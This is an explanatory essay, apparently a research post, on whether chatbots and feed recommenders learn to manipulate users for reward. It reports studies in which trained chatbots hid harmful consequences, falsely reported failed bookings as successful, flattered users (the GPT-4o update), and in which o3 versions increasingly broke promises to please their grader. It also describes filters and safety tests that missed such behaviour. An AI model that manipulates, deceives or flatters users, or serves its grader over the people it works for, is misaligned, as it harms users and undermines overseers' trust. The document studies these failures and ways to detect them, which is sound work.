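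The strategy learned in Action-advice is the closest to the kind that the thirty-item learner would have to find. Training adds up the ratings over the whole conversation, so the first reply gets credit for what happens after the user's decision. The chatbot learned to omit harmful consequences, and users then took the harmful action much more often. If changing a user's opinion about one activity counts as tampering, the chatbot discovered a small tampering strategy.

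But this strategy is much easier to find than one that requires choosing seven right items in a row. The reward arrives one turn later, the chatbot sometimes behaved this way before training, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the good experiences after harmful actions are unrealistic. Users may also have liked replies without warnings regardless of what they did next. Retraining the chatbot with users whose decisions don't depend on its advice would show how much of the behaviour came from the delayed reward.

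Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, a word they reserve for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a user's preferences or values.

They also tried training over longer conversations of up to ten steps, where slower strategies could increase reward. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective. For now, the result suggests that knowing how to persuade people doesn't solve the problem of working out which earlier replies led to a later reward. The language model quickly found strategies for seeking approval, but the experiment gives little evidence that it could find one that requires a long sequence of worse-rated replies.

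The experiments also did not include real users. Williams and colleagues point to a separate study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Those annotators approved of wrong answers, so this result is also a case of winning immediate approval.

### Safeguards that changed the strategy

Williams and colleagues tried two main ways of preventing the behaviour. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training, but this had little effect on therapy-talk, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the data.

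The other safeguard was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. Different versions of this filter used a generic instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. One version kept the rejected conversations in the training data as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had accepted.

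In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. By the test above, the filter blocked a way of winning approval and pushed the chatbot towards changing users' plans. A filter that looks for false statements will easily miss this, since each sentence may be true and sound considerate.

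Ordinary safety tests were also poor at detecting the problem. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). When only 2 percent of therapy-talk users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores even where it hadn't reduced the harmful behaviour. A chatbot that behaves worst with a few recognisable users can pass a test that doesn't include such users.

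### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, approval-seeking reached a very large number of real users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an updated model that had passed the company's checks flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified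 the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

The checks before release also included an outer loop, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The A/B test and most of the automated evaluations gave good results, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

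This is a case of winning immediate approval, because the model was rewarded for thumbs-up ratings. A user who already enjoys praise can give a thumbs-up right away, without the model first having to change them. Some users may have become angrier or more impulsive, but OpenAI doesn't report that the model gained anything from such changes, so in the terms used for recommenders they would be preference drift. The update was also available for only about four days, which is too short to reveal a strategy that increases reward over months.

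OpenAI's own explanation fits this classification. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions change over time. Measuring longer-term feedback might reduce flattery, because people may tire of a chatbot that praises everything. But a learner or an A/B test that rewards continued use over months would also reward a chatbot for making its users more dependent on it, so this correction could create an incentive to tamper.

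### How training makes a behaviour more common

Language models already produce some agreeable and some disagreeable replies, and training changes how often each kind occurs, so the chatbots in these cases didn't have to invent flattery. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper tests the framework on several training procedures and models. Such measurements would give researchers a common way to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments about what training encourages.

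*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation makes the change in a trait's average level proportional to the covariance between the trait and reward. If a share q of responses has the trait, and those responses earn d more reward on average than the rest, the covariance is

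q × (1 − q) × d

The covariance is zero if no response has the trait, however much reward it would bring.

The same calculation applies to feed ranking. For the gradual user at p = 1.10, a recommender with 10 percent exploration opens one session in thirty with a right item and gains 0.86 clicks, so the covariance is about 0.028. For the threshold user, showing seven right items in a row gains more (5.95 clicks), but such a run is so rare that the covariance is about a hundred million times smaller. Language models start from different frequencies. Human writing is full of encouragement and persuasion, so a language model may use a persuasive tactic in one reply in a hundred before any feedback training, whereas a recommender has no comparable reason to show seven right items in a row.

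*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how much a behaviour's starting frequency matters. Its language models play a game in which using a key usually works, but a good player recognises when to switch to a hammer. When one in 23 decisions in the models' initial training text showed the switch, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups of samples learned to make it, and training closed 83 percent of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer in that text, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key and left the models playing worse than before.

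Trying an action in one situation can also teach a model to use it elsewhere. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Williams and colleagues similarly found that harmful behaviour the chatbot learned in one setting often appeared in others. A chatbot therefore may not need to discover a manipulative tactic separately for drinkers and gamblers. Ranking networks also generalise, but they learn from a particular set of users and items and lack a language model's knowledge of what drinkers and gamblers have in common.

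Selection also makes discovery harder to define. In the *Trait Hitchhiking* experiments, traits spread when they correlated with reward. Suppose users reward warm replies, which also make them dependent on the chatbot. Training would then make dependence more common even if dependent users gave no better ratings than anyone else. This would be preference drift, not the discovery of tampering. To separate the two, experimenters would have to vary warmth and dependence separately and measure the reward from each.

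### Acting on beliefs about what earns reward

A language model might also find a strategy without trying it first, by acting on a belief about what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test at Apollo Research and OpenAI for whether models act on such beliefs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

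They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents state that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, the preferences are the other way round. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate an example. Both copies then face a situation in which they can finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise. The measure is

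(rate of breaking the promise when the grader favours completion) − (rate when the grader favours honesty)

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 points in an early version (40 and 24 percent) to 78 points in a late version (87 and 9 percent). Across 14 coding evaluations about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or the company's leadership.

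Coverage may therefore matter less for discovery by such a model. The copies changed their behaviour after reading documents about the grader's preferences, even though nobody then rewarded them for doing so. In principle, a reward-seeking chatbot that believed lonely users give higher ratings could try to make users lonely without having found the strategy in training. But Højmark and colleagues tested code and promises, not influence over people, and they limit their conclusions to those tasks. Their experiment shows that a model can act on a belief about reward, but not whether it can plan to change a user slowly.

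The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It did not find the effect.

One reason might be that language models are trained on more varied tasks than feed recommenders. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to earn reward, with ordinary behaviour that earns reward without that reasoning. In this model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over the ordinary behaviour, even if it starts out very rare. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that working out what the grader rewards can help in every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind helps only there. This pressure is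 weak in a feed recommender that performs a single task for a single, fixed measure of engagement.

An ordinary ranking network also lacks the necessary concepts. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. His example of hacking without seeking is a program that steered a boat in circles to collect reward but had no concept of a reward process. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained may also hack reward without seeking it. When the researchers let one write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and seldom gave an openly harmful motive, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

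A click-trained recommender is in the same position as the boat. It can learn to tamper if its data connect early recommendations with later clicks, but it can't learn about polarisation from text and then plan to cause it. Reports of language models reasoning about their graders are therefore poor evidence about a recommender that consists only of a ranking network, but better evidence about one that uses a language model to choose what people see.

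## Whether deployed recommenders would find such strategies

Most feeds still come from ranking networks, and engineers train few of these for long-term outcomes. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* reports that companies almost always train on short-term metrics, because long-term outcomes are hard to measure and to trace to particular recommendations. Rawat found few well-documented real-world uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models.

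Some platforms have nevertheless described learners with longer horizons. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) presents a policy-gradient learner that YouTube uses. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) presents one from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The table compares them with Spotify's podcast recommender.

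| | YouTube | Kuaishou | Spotify podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Clicks, watch time and other activity | A quick return to the app, plus watch time and interactions | Continued listening to the recommended show |
| Horizon | 4 to 10 hours | Many visits, with γ = 0.95 per visit | About 60 days |
| State | A network's summary of the videos watched | User profile, usage statistics and the last three requests | Tastes, and listening history with each show |
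| Choice | Millions of videos | Eight weights for combining existing scores | Podcast shows |
| Exploration | Random sampling among likely videos | Random variation in the weights, and a bonus for unfamiliar histories | None of its own; it learns from historical data |

### How far credit reaches at YouTube

The YouTube learner nominates videos, and a separate model ranks them along with nominations from other systems. A video gets credit for the reward that follows over the next 4 to 10 hours. That window could cover an evening of watching one video after another, but not a change of opinion that takes weeks.

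Another design choice rules out much of the tampering in the thirty-item example. The learner trains only on videos that earned a reward, and a recommendation that nobody clicks on earns none. Chen and colleagues also leave unclicked videos out of the user state, because they assume people hardly notice them. In the example, the left-leaning user ignores nine out of ten right-leaning items but reacts to them just by seeing them, so the learner would not train on most of the recommendations that change the user.

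At p = 1.10, a learner that counted every recommendation would credit an opening right item with 12.86 clicks and an opening left item with 12. If it counts only the items that the user clicks on, the average credit becomes

right: 0.1 × (1 + 29 × 0.44) = 1.38

left: 0.4 × (1 + 29 × 0.40) = 5.04

The learner would then strongly favor left items. Even an item that immediately raised the user's click probability to 0.75 would do better only if the user clicked it at least 22 percent of the time. The design still allows strategies that work through videos people choose to watch, such as the first episode of an addictive series.

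The training data come from earlier versions and from other recommenders on the site, so Chen and colleagues have to reweight them. An exact correction would multiply three ratios, comparing how often the new and old policies

- reach the same user state
- choose the same video in that state
- make the same later recommendations.

The product varies too much to be useful, so the learner uses only the second ratio, capped at about 20. In effect, it estimates what would happen if the recommender changed one recommendation and then carried on as before. Over repeated retraining, this is enough to find a gradual strategy one step at a time, provided the strategy works through watched videos. However, it gives no credit for the early steps of a strategy with a threshold.

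In a live experiment, adapting the method's correction to pages with several recommendations increased watch time by a modest 0.85 percent. Rawat points out that none of the experiments isolated the effect of looking ahead, so the gain may be unrelated to delayed rewards.

YouTube also tested SlateQ, which estimates a long-term value for each video and adds these values to score a list. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* describes SlateQ's goal as total engagement in a single viewing session, which again leaves out slow changes in users.

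### Rewards that depend on people coming back

Kuaishou's learner has a much longer horizon, because its main reward depends on how soon a user opens the app again. With γ at 0.95 per visit, a reward fourteen visits away counts about half as much as an immediate one. On the earlier, generous estimate from the Twitter experiment, an opposing item increases total clicks only if nearly 800 items from the user's own side follow it. Few YouTube users would watch that many videos in ten hours, but a Kuaishou user who watches sixty short videos per visit would watch that many in about thirteen visits.

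Eight existing models predict how a user will respond to each video, for example by watching to the end, liking it or commenting. The learner sets the weight of each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest combined scores. Eight weights are far easier to explore than millions of videos. The training also gives a bonus for reaching histories that the learner has rarely seen, much like the optimistic methods that open combination locks. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore closer to being true here than at YouTube.

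However, the small set of actions also limits the strategies available. None of the eight weights represents opposing political views, so the learner could carry out the thirty-item strategy only if videos expressing those views had distinctive scores. If arguments brought people back to the app, it might more easily learn to favour videos that provoke comments.

In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared this learner with an automated search for good weights. After 100 days, the learner had 0.2 percent more daily users than the search, and its users opened the app 0.45 percent more often. The advantage grew slowly for the first 80 days and quickly over the last 20. Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to continued training, but users gradually forming a habit of opening the app could produce the same pattern.

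Spotify's engineers set out to encourage habits. They hypothesized that recommendations help in the long term when a listener starts returning regularly to a particular show, so their system predicts how much a user will listen to a show in the future if they try it now. In one A/B test, the system increased affected users' listening from recommendations by 81 percent over 60 days.

A new listening habit counts as tampering under the broad definition used here, although many listeners would welcome it. Other listeners may only have learned about a show they already would have liked. In either case, people supplied the strategy of building habits to increase listening, and the system learned only which shows would keep which listeners.

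The same hypothesis makes the learner miss other strategies, because it credits a recommendation only with later listening to the recommended show. For the thirty-item user, the whole gain from a right item comes through clicks on left items, so a learner designed this way would never count that gain.

Facebook has used a reinforcement learner with an even smaller choice of actions. Rawat describes a deep Q-network, built with Facebook's Horizon platform, that decides whether to send or drop each notification. It replaced an older system that missed benefits that came long after a notification. Coverage is a minor problem because the learner has only two actions, does some exploration and is retrained daily on its own results. Notifications could plausibly create a habit of checking the app, and a learner like this could detect that effect. But its reward can include a penalty for each notification,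 and a controller keeps the number sent close to the old system's level.

### Recommenders that generate their suggestions

Since 2025, some platforms have begun to replace the usual chain of nomination and ranking models with one generative model, which produces an item much as a language model produces a word. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes such a model at Kuaishou, in two feeds that reach 400 million people a day. After it was trained with reinforcement learning to match users' preferences, the model alone performed as well as the system it was meant to replace. When a separate reward model selected among its suggestions, users of one feed spent 0.54 percent more time in the app, and users of the other spent 1.24 percent more.

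A generative model doesn't necessarily plan ahead. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains one with reinforcement learning and simulated user comments. Its reward depends on whether it suggests the item the user chose next in the log. Changing the user can't increase that reward, so premise 1 fails even though the training uses reinforcement learning and a language model.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the horizon to a whole session. It also learns only from logs, but it corrects for several consecutive recommendations instead of one. This gives more accurate credit to a sequence that the old policy rarely completed, provided the log contains it. The old and new policies also differ in how often they reach each user state. Engineers can't compute this difference in practice, but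 the method adds no further bias by leaving it out.

Research is also moving towards recommenders that ask questions, use tools and remember earlier conversations. *Autonomous Information Seeking* counts about 30 papers on such systems in 2024 and about 90 in 2025. These systems could learn far more about a user's state than clicks reveal, which would make premise 3 easier to meet, but remembering more doesn't extend the horizon of the reward.

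### What A/B tests can select

A/B tests can act as an outer loop that selects versions of a recommender by their long-run results. This makes the most common defence of deployed recommenders, that they have a short horizon, weaker than it seems.

Suppose an operator of the thirty-item feed tests a version that replaces one item in a hundred, at random, with a right item. Each replacement loses 0.3 clicks immediately and adds 0.4 × (p − 1) to the click probability of every later left item. At p = 1.10, the new version gains about 0.08 clicks per session on average. A test with 16,000 users in each group would usually detect this gain, and the operator might then try two items in a hundred, without anyone planning a sequence or knowing why engagement rose.

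At p = 1.03, the same version loses about 0.04 clicks per session, so the operator would reject it. A tampering strategy exists at that value, but it requires showing the right items at the start, and this test varies only their overall share. When right items are placed at random, they increase total clicks only if p is above about 1.052. An outer loop therefore finds strategies that the available settings can produce and misses ones that depend on careful timing.

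Platforms do search in this way. Cai and colleagues compared their learner with the cross-entropy method, which they describe as widely used for choosing ranking weights. The method tries many settings, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. At YouTube, each successful version became the baseline for the next experiment and supplied the training data for it. YouTube selected versions mainly by watch time over several days, so its search could favour faster effects than one based on monthly retention.

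Long-run goals can also enter through the immediate reward. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* mentions a large video service whose engineers trained on measures such as repeated consumption and persistent topics, because these predict later engagement. A learner rewarded for persistent topics could earn more by narrowing a user's interests, even with γ at 0. Spotify's *Impatient Bandits* (2023) similarly chooses podcasts for long-term engagement, using feedback as it arrives instead of waiting for the final outcome.

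On platforms whose learners look only a few hours ahead, this makes selection among versions of the recommender a more plausible route to tampering than unaided learning. But none of it shows that such an outer loop has selected a tampering strategy.

### Noise, exploration and constant retraining

Another reason to expect little tampering is that long-run effects are hard to detect. Spotify's researchers compare estimating the effect of one recommendation over several months to estimating that of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. They report that the effects of even large, lasting changes to recommendations are often hard to distinguish from noise in big A/B tests.

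By contrast, Cai and colleagues consider a 0.01 percent change in retention statistically significant on the short-video platform Kuaishou. A platform with many users who each open the app often can therefore detect a small difference between two complete policies. The comparison doesn't show which recommendation caused the difference, so scale helps an outer loop more than it helps a learner that must assign credit to individual items.

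Engineers can reduce the amount of data a learner needs by building in assumptions about how users change. In illustrative experiments, Spotify's assumption about listening habits reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. But such assumptions only help the learner find strategies that rely on the assumed kind of change. A learner without them could in principle find any strategy, though Spotify's evidence suggests it would rarely have enough data.

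Deployed recommenders also explore little. Chen and colleagues rejected ε-greedy exploration at YouTube because random videos could be inappropriate and annoy users. They instead sampled from videos to which the policy already gives a high probability, a method that seldom shows a long run of unpopular ones. In an experiment that gave this version to 5 percent of users, training on the resulting data increased watch time by only 0.07 percent.

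Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* that too little exploration can leave a recommender stuck at a local maximum, while too much makes its estimates of future reward unstable. In their simulations, separating the randomness of the policy from the randomness of users made learning more robust. Engineers would adopt such a method to improve recommendations, but it would also make tampering strategies easier to find. Learned simulators could have the same effect.

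Retraining is also a serious obstacle to slow strategies. YouTube's learner receives new data within a day, and both the videos and users' behaviour change quickly. If a strategy takes two months to produce a reward, the policy that started it will have changed many times by then, and the final reward will reflect the decisions of many versions. However, retraining can help a learner find gradual strategies. Facebook's notification learner at first performed about as well as the older system, and it improved as it trained on more of its own data.

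### Other components and hand-set rules

A learner usually controls only part of what people see. At YouTube, the final ranking model could put a right-leaning item at the bottom of a left-leaning user's page because few such users would click on it, and the user might then never see it. At Spotify, separate teams work on the home page, search and playlists, and each tries to improve its own immediate results. A show that becomes valuable only after several recommendations therefore depends on the work of more than one team.

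This protects users from the first stage of the thirty-item strategy but not from the second. Once a user has become more partisan, a ranking model that maximises immediate clicks will show left items anyway. A component that can place a few items directly in front of the user could therefore start the strategy and leave the rest to ordinary ranking. Generative recommenders further reduce the need for coordination because one model replaces several.

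Operators also add rules and controls. In October 2026, Meta introduced a way for Facebook users to describe in their own words what they want to see. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) explains that the system combines these requests with its existing signals, so later behaviour may still outweigh them. A firm instruction to exclude a topic would block any strategy that needs that topic. But users can't exclude a strategy they haven't noticed, and seven opposing articles in a row might look like an attempt to broaden their reading.

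Engineers may also find strategies that no learner would find. Google's decision to show fewer ads and Spotify's focus on habits both came from people who measured or guessed how users change. A company with the same tools could write a harmful strategy into the system, and the obstacles above would do little to prevent it.

### What studies of deployed systems can detect

The platforms' published experiments mostly measure engagement. Chen and colleagues tracked watch time and the number of videos viewed, and Cai and colleagues tracked return visits and daily users, but neither group measured tastes or opinions. Chen and colleagues took a 0.53 percent increase in the number of videos YouTube users watched as a sign of greater enjoyment. Trattner notes that people may also finish a video because it frightens them or they want to check whether it is true.

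Outside researchers can measure opinions, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, but their results don't connect the change in views to later engagement or to the learner's reward. Dean and colleagues cite research linking recommenders to addiction and radicalisation, and attribute such harms to designers who fail to account for how their systems change users. If they are right, these effects are mainly preference drift and can occur without the learner being rewarded for them.

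Polarisation on a platform is weak evidence that its recommender has learned to polarise users, since drift in users' views or the departure of moderate users can also produce it. Even if partisans click more, the recommender may have gained those clicks by accident. It has discovered the strategy only if its learned policy depends on that gain.

Audits with automated accounts can record how a feed responds to a pattern of clicks, but an automated account has no opinions to change. If its programmers give it fixed click probabilities, it behaves like a user with p = 1. The recommender might still carry out the first steps of a tampering strategy, but the audit could not show whether those steps work on people.

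A short audit can also miss tampering. A record of only the first seven items shown to the thirty-item user would contain mostly opposing views and few clicks, so the recommender would appear to sacrifice engagement for diversity. Slower strategies need even longer studies. Kuaishou's advantage was still growing after 80 days, and a short experiment on Pandora would have greatly underestimated listeners' reaction to ads.

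Averages can also hide tampering that affects only a few users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot behaved harmfully only with the 2 percent of simulated users who rewarded such behavior. If a feed changed 2 percent of its users and left the rest alone, the average effect would be one fiftieth as large as the effect on those users. A study of the average would need about 2,500 times as many people to detect the effect as a study of only those users. A null result is much more informative if the researchers also examined the groups that a learner could most easily single out.

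### Telling discovery from drift in a live system

A policy that gives up engagement early and gains more later deserves suspicion, but it may not be tampering. A recommender may show unfamiliar items to find out what a user likes and then use that information to make better suggestions. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner did both in the same session.

An operator could distinguish the two explanations by switching users to a fixed feed after the early phase. In the thirty-item example, one random group would see seven right items and another would see seven left items. Both would then see twenty-three left items, whatever they had clicked on. If right items change the user with p = 1.10, the first group would average 17.25 clicks on those twenty-three items and the second group 9.2. If the early items only gave the recommender information, both groups would average 9.2, because the fixed feed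 doesn't use that information.

This test is far more sensitive than a comparison of total engagement. At p = 1.03, four right items lead to about 1.3 extra clicks on the twenty-six left items that follow. An operator could detect that with about 60 users in each group, compared with 10,200 for the net gain of 0.105 clicks. Real users vary more than the simulated ones. The operator would also have to know which early items to test, but could get them from the learned policy.

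The same idea would help explain why the policy's advantage grew in Kuaishou's live test. The company could give the policy from day 100 to a random group of people who had never used it. If the full advantage appeared immediately, the learner had been improving, whereas if it built up over weeks again, the users had been changing. To measure slow effects, the company would need to keep a random group of users on the old policy for months, then give them and the new policy's users the same feed. Google used this kind of design to measure how people learn to respond to ads.

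These experiments can show that a policy changes users and that the change increases engagement, but not that the learner adopted the policy for that reason. To test this, engineers would have to make the comparison described earlier, retraining the policy without credit for gains that come from changes in users. If the suspicious sequence still appeared across repeated training runs, it probably came from drift, behavior carried over from the old policy, or some other benefit.

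Removing exactly the right credit is difficult on real data, because a longer visit may reflect a changed taste, a better suggestion or both. Setting γ to 0 is easier, but it removes the credit for every delayed benefit. Cai and colleagues made a similar comparison in a simulator based on Kuaishou data. Users returned after 2.001 days on average with γ at 0, and after 1.961 days with γ at 0.9. The higher γ brought users back slightly sooner, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did so by changing them. To get closer to an answer, engineers could fit a simulator to randomised experiments, then train one learner on users who change and another on users who don't. They would then need to test on real people whether the difference between the two policies has the predicted effect.

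Repeated training also helps identify where a strategy came from. Engineers would need to check whether it was already common in the logs, whether a rule or reward had encouraged it, and whether an A/B test had selected it. Without the records to check this, a policy that copied tampering from its predecessor would look much like one that discovered it.

### Who could run these tests

Only platforms have most of what these tests require: complete logs, old versions of the policy, the training code and the power to assign users to different feeds. Even they may lack some of the records. Chen and colleagues could not log how likely YouTube's earlier recommenders had been to choose each video, partly because other teams controlled many of those systems, so they estimated the probabilities with another part of the network. Horizon, by contrast, records the probability of each action when it makes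 the decision.

Some companies release part of their data. *KuaiRand* (2022) contains usage records from Kuaishou, including responses to randomly chosen videos, and Cai and colleagues used it to build their simulator. Outside researchers can use these records to study how people respond to videos that the recommender did not select for them. Spotify kept the podcast data behind *Impatient Bandits* confidential but released a synthetic dataset that leads to similar findings. To find out which strategies a deployed recommender learned, researchers would also need its policy and training history.

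The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which gives outside researchers a limited point of comparison. People who choose that version probably differ from those who don't, so researchers would have to randomly assign volunteers to the two versions and follow them for months. They could then measure the total effect of a personalised feed on opinions and engagement, but not how much of that effect the learner was trained to produce.
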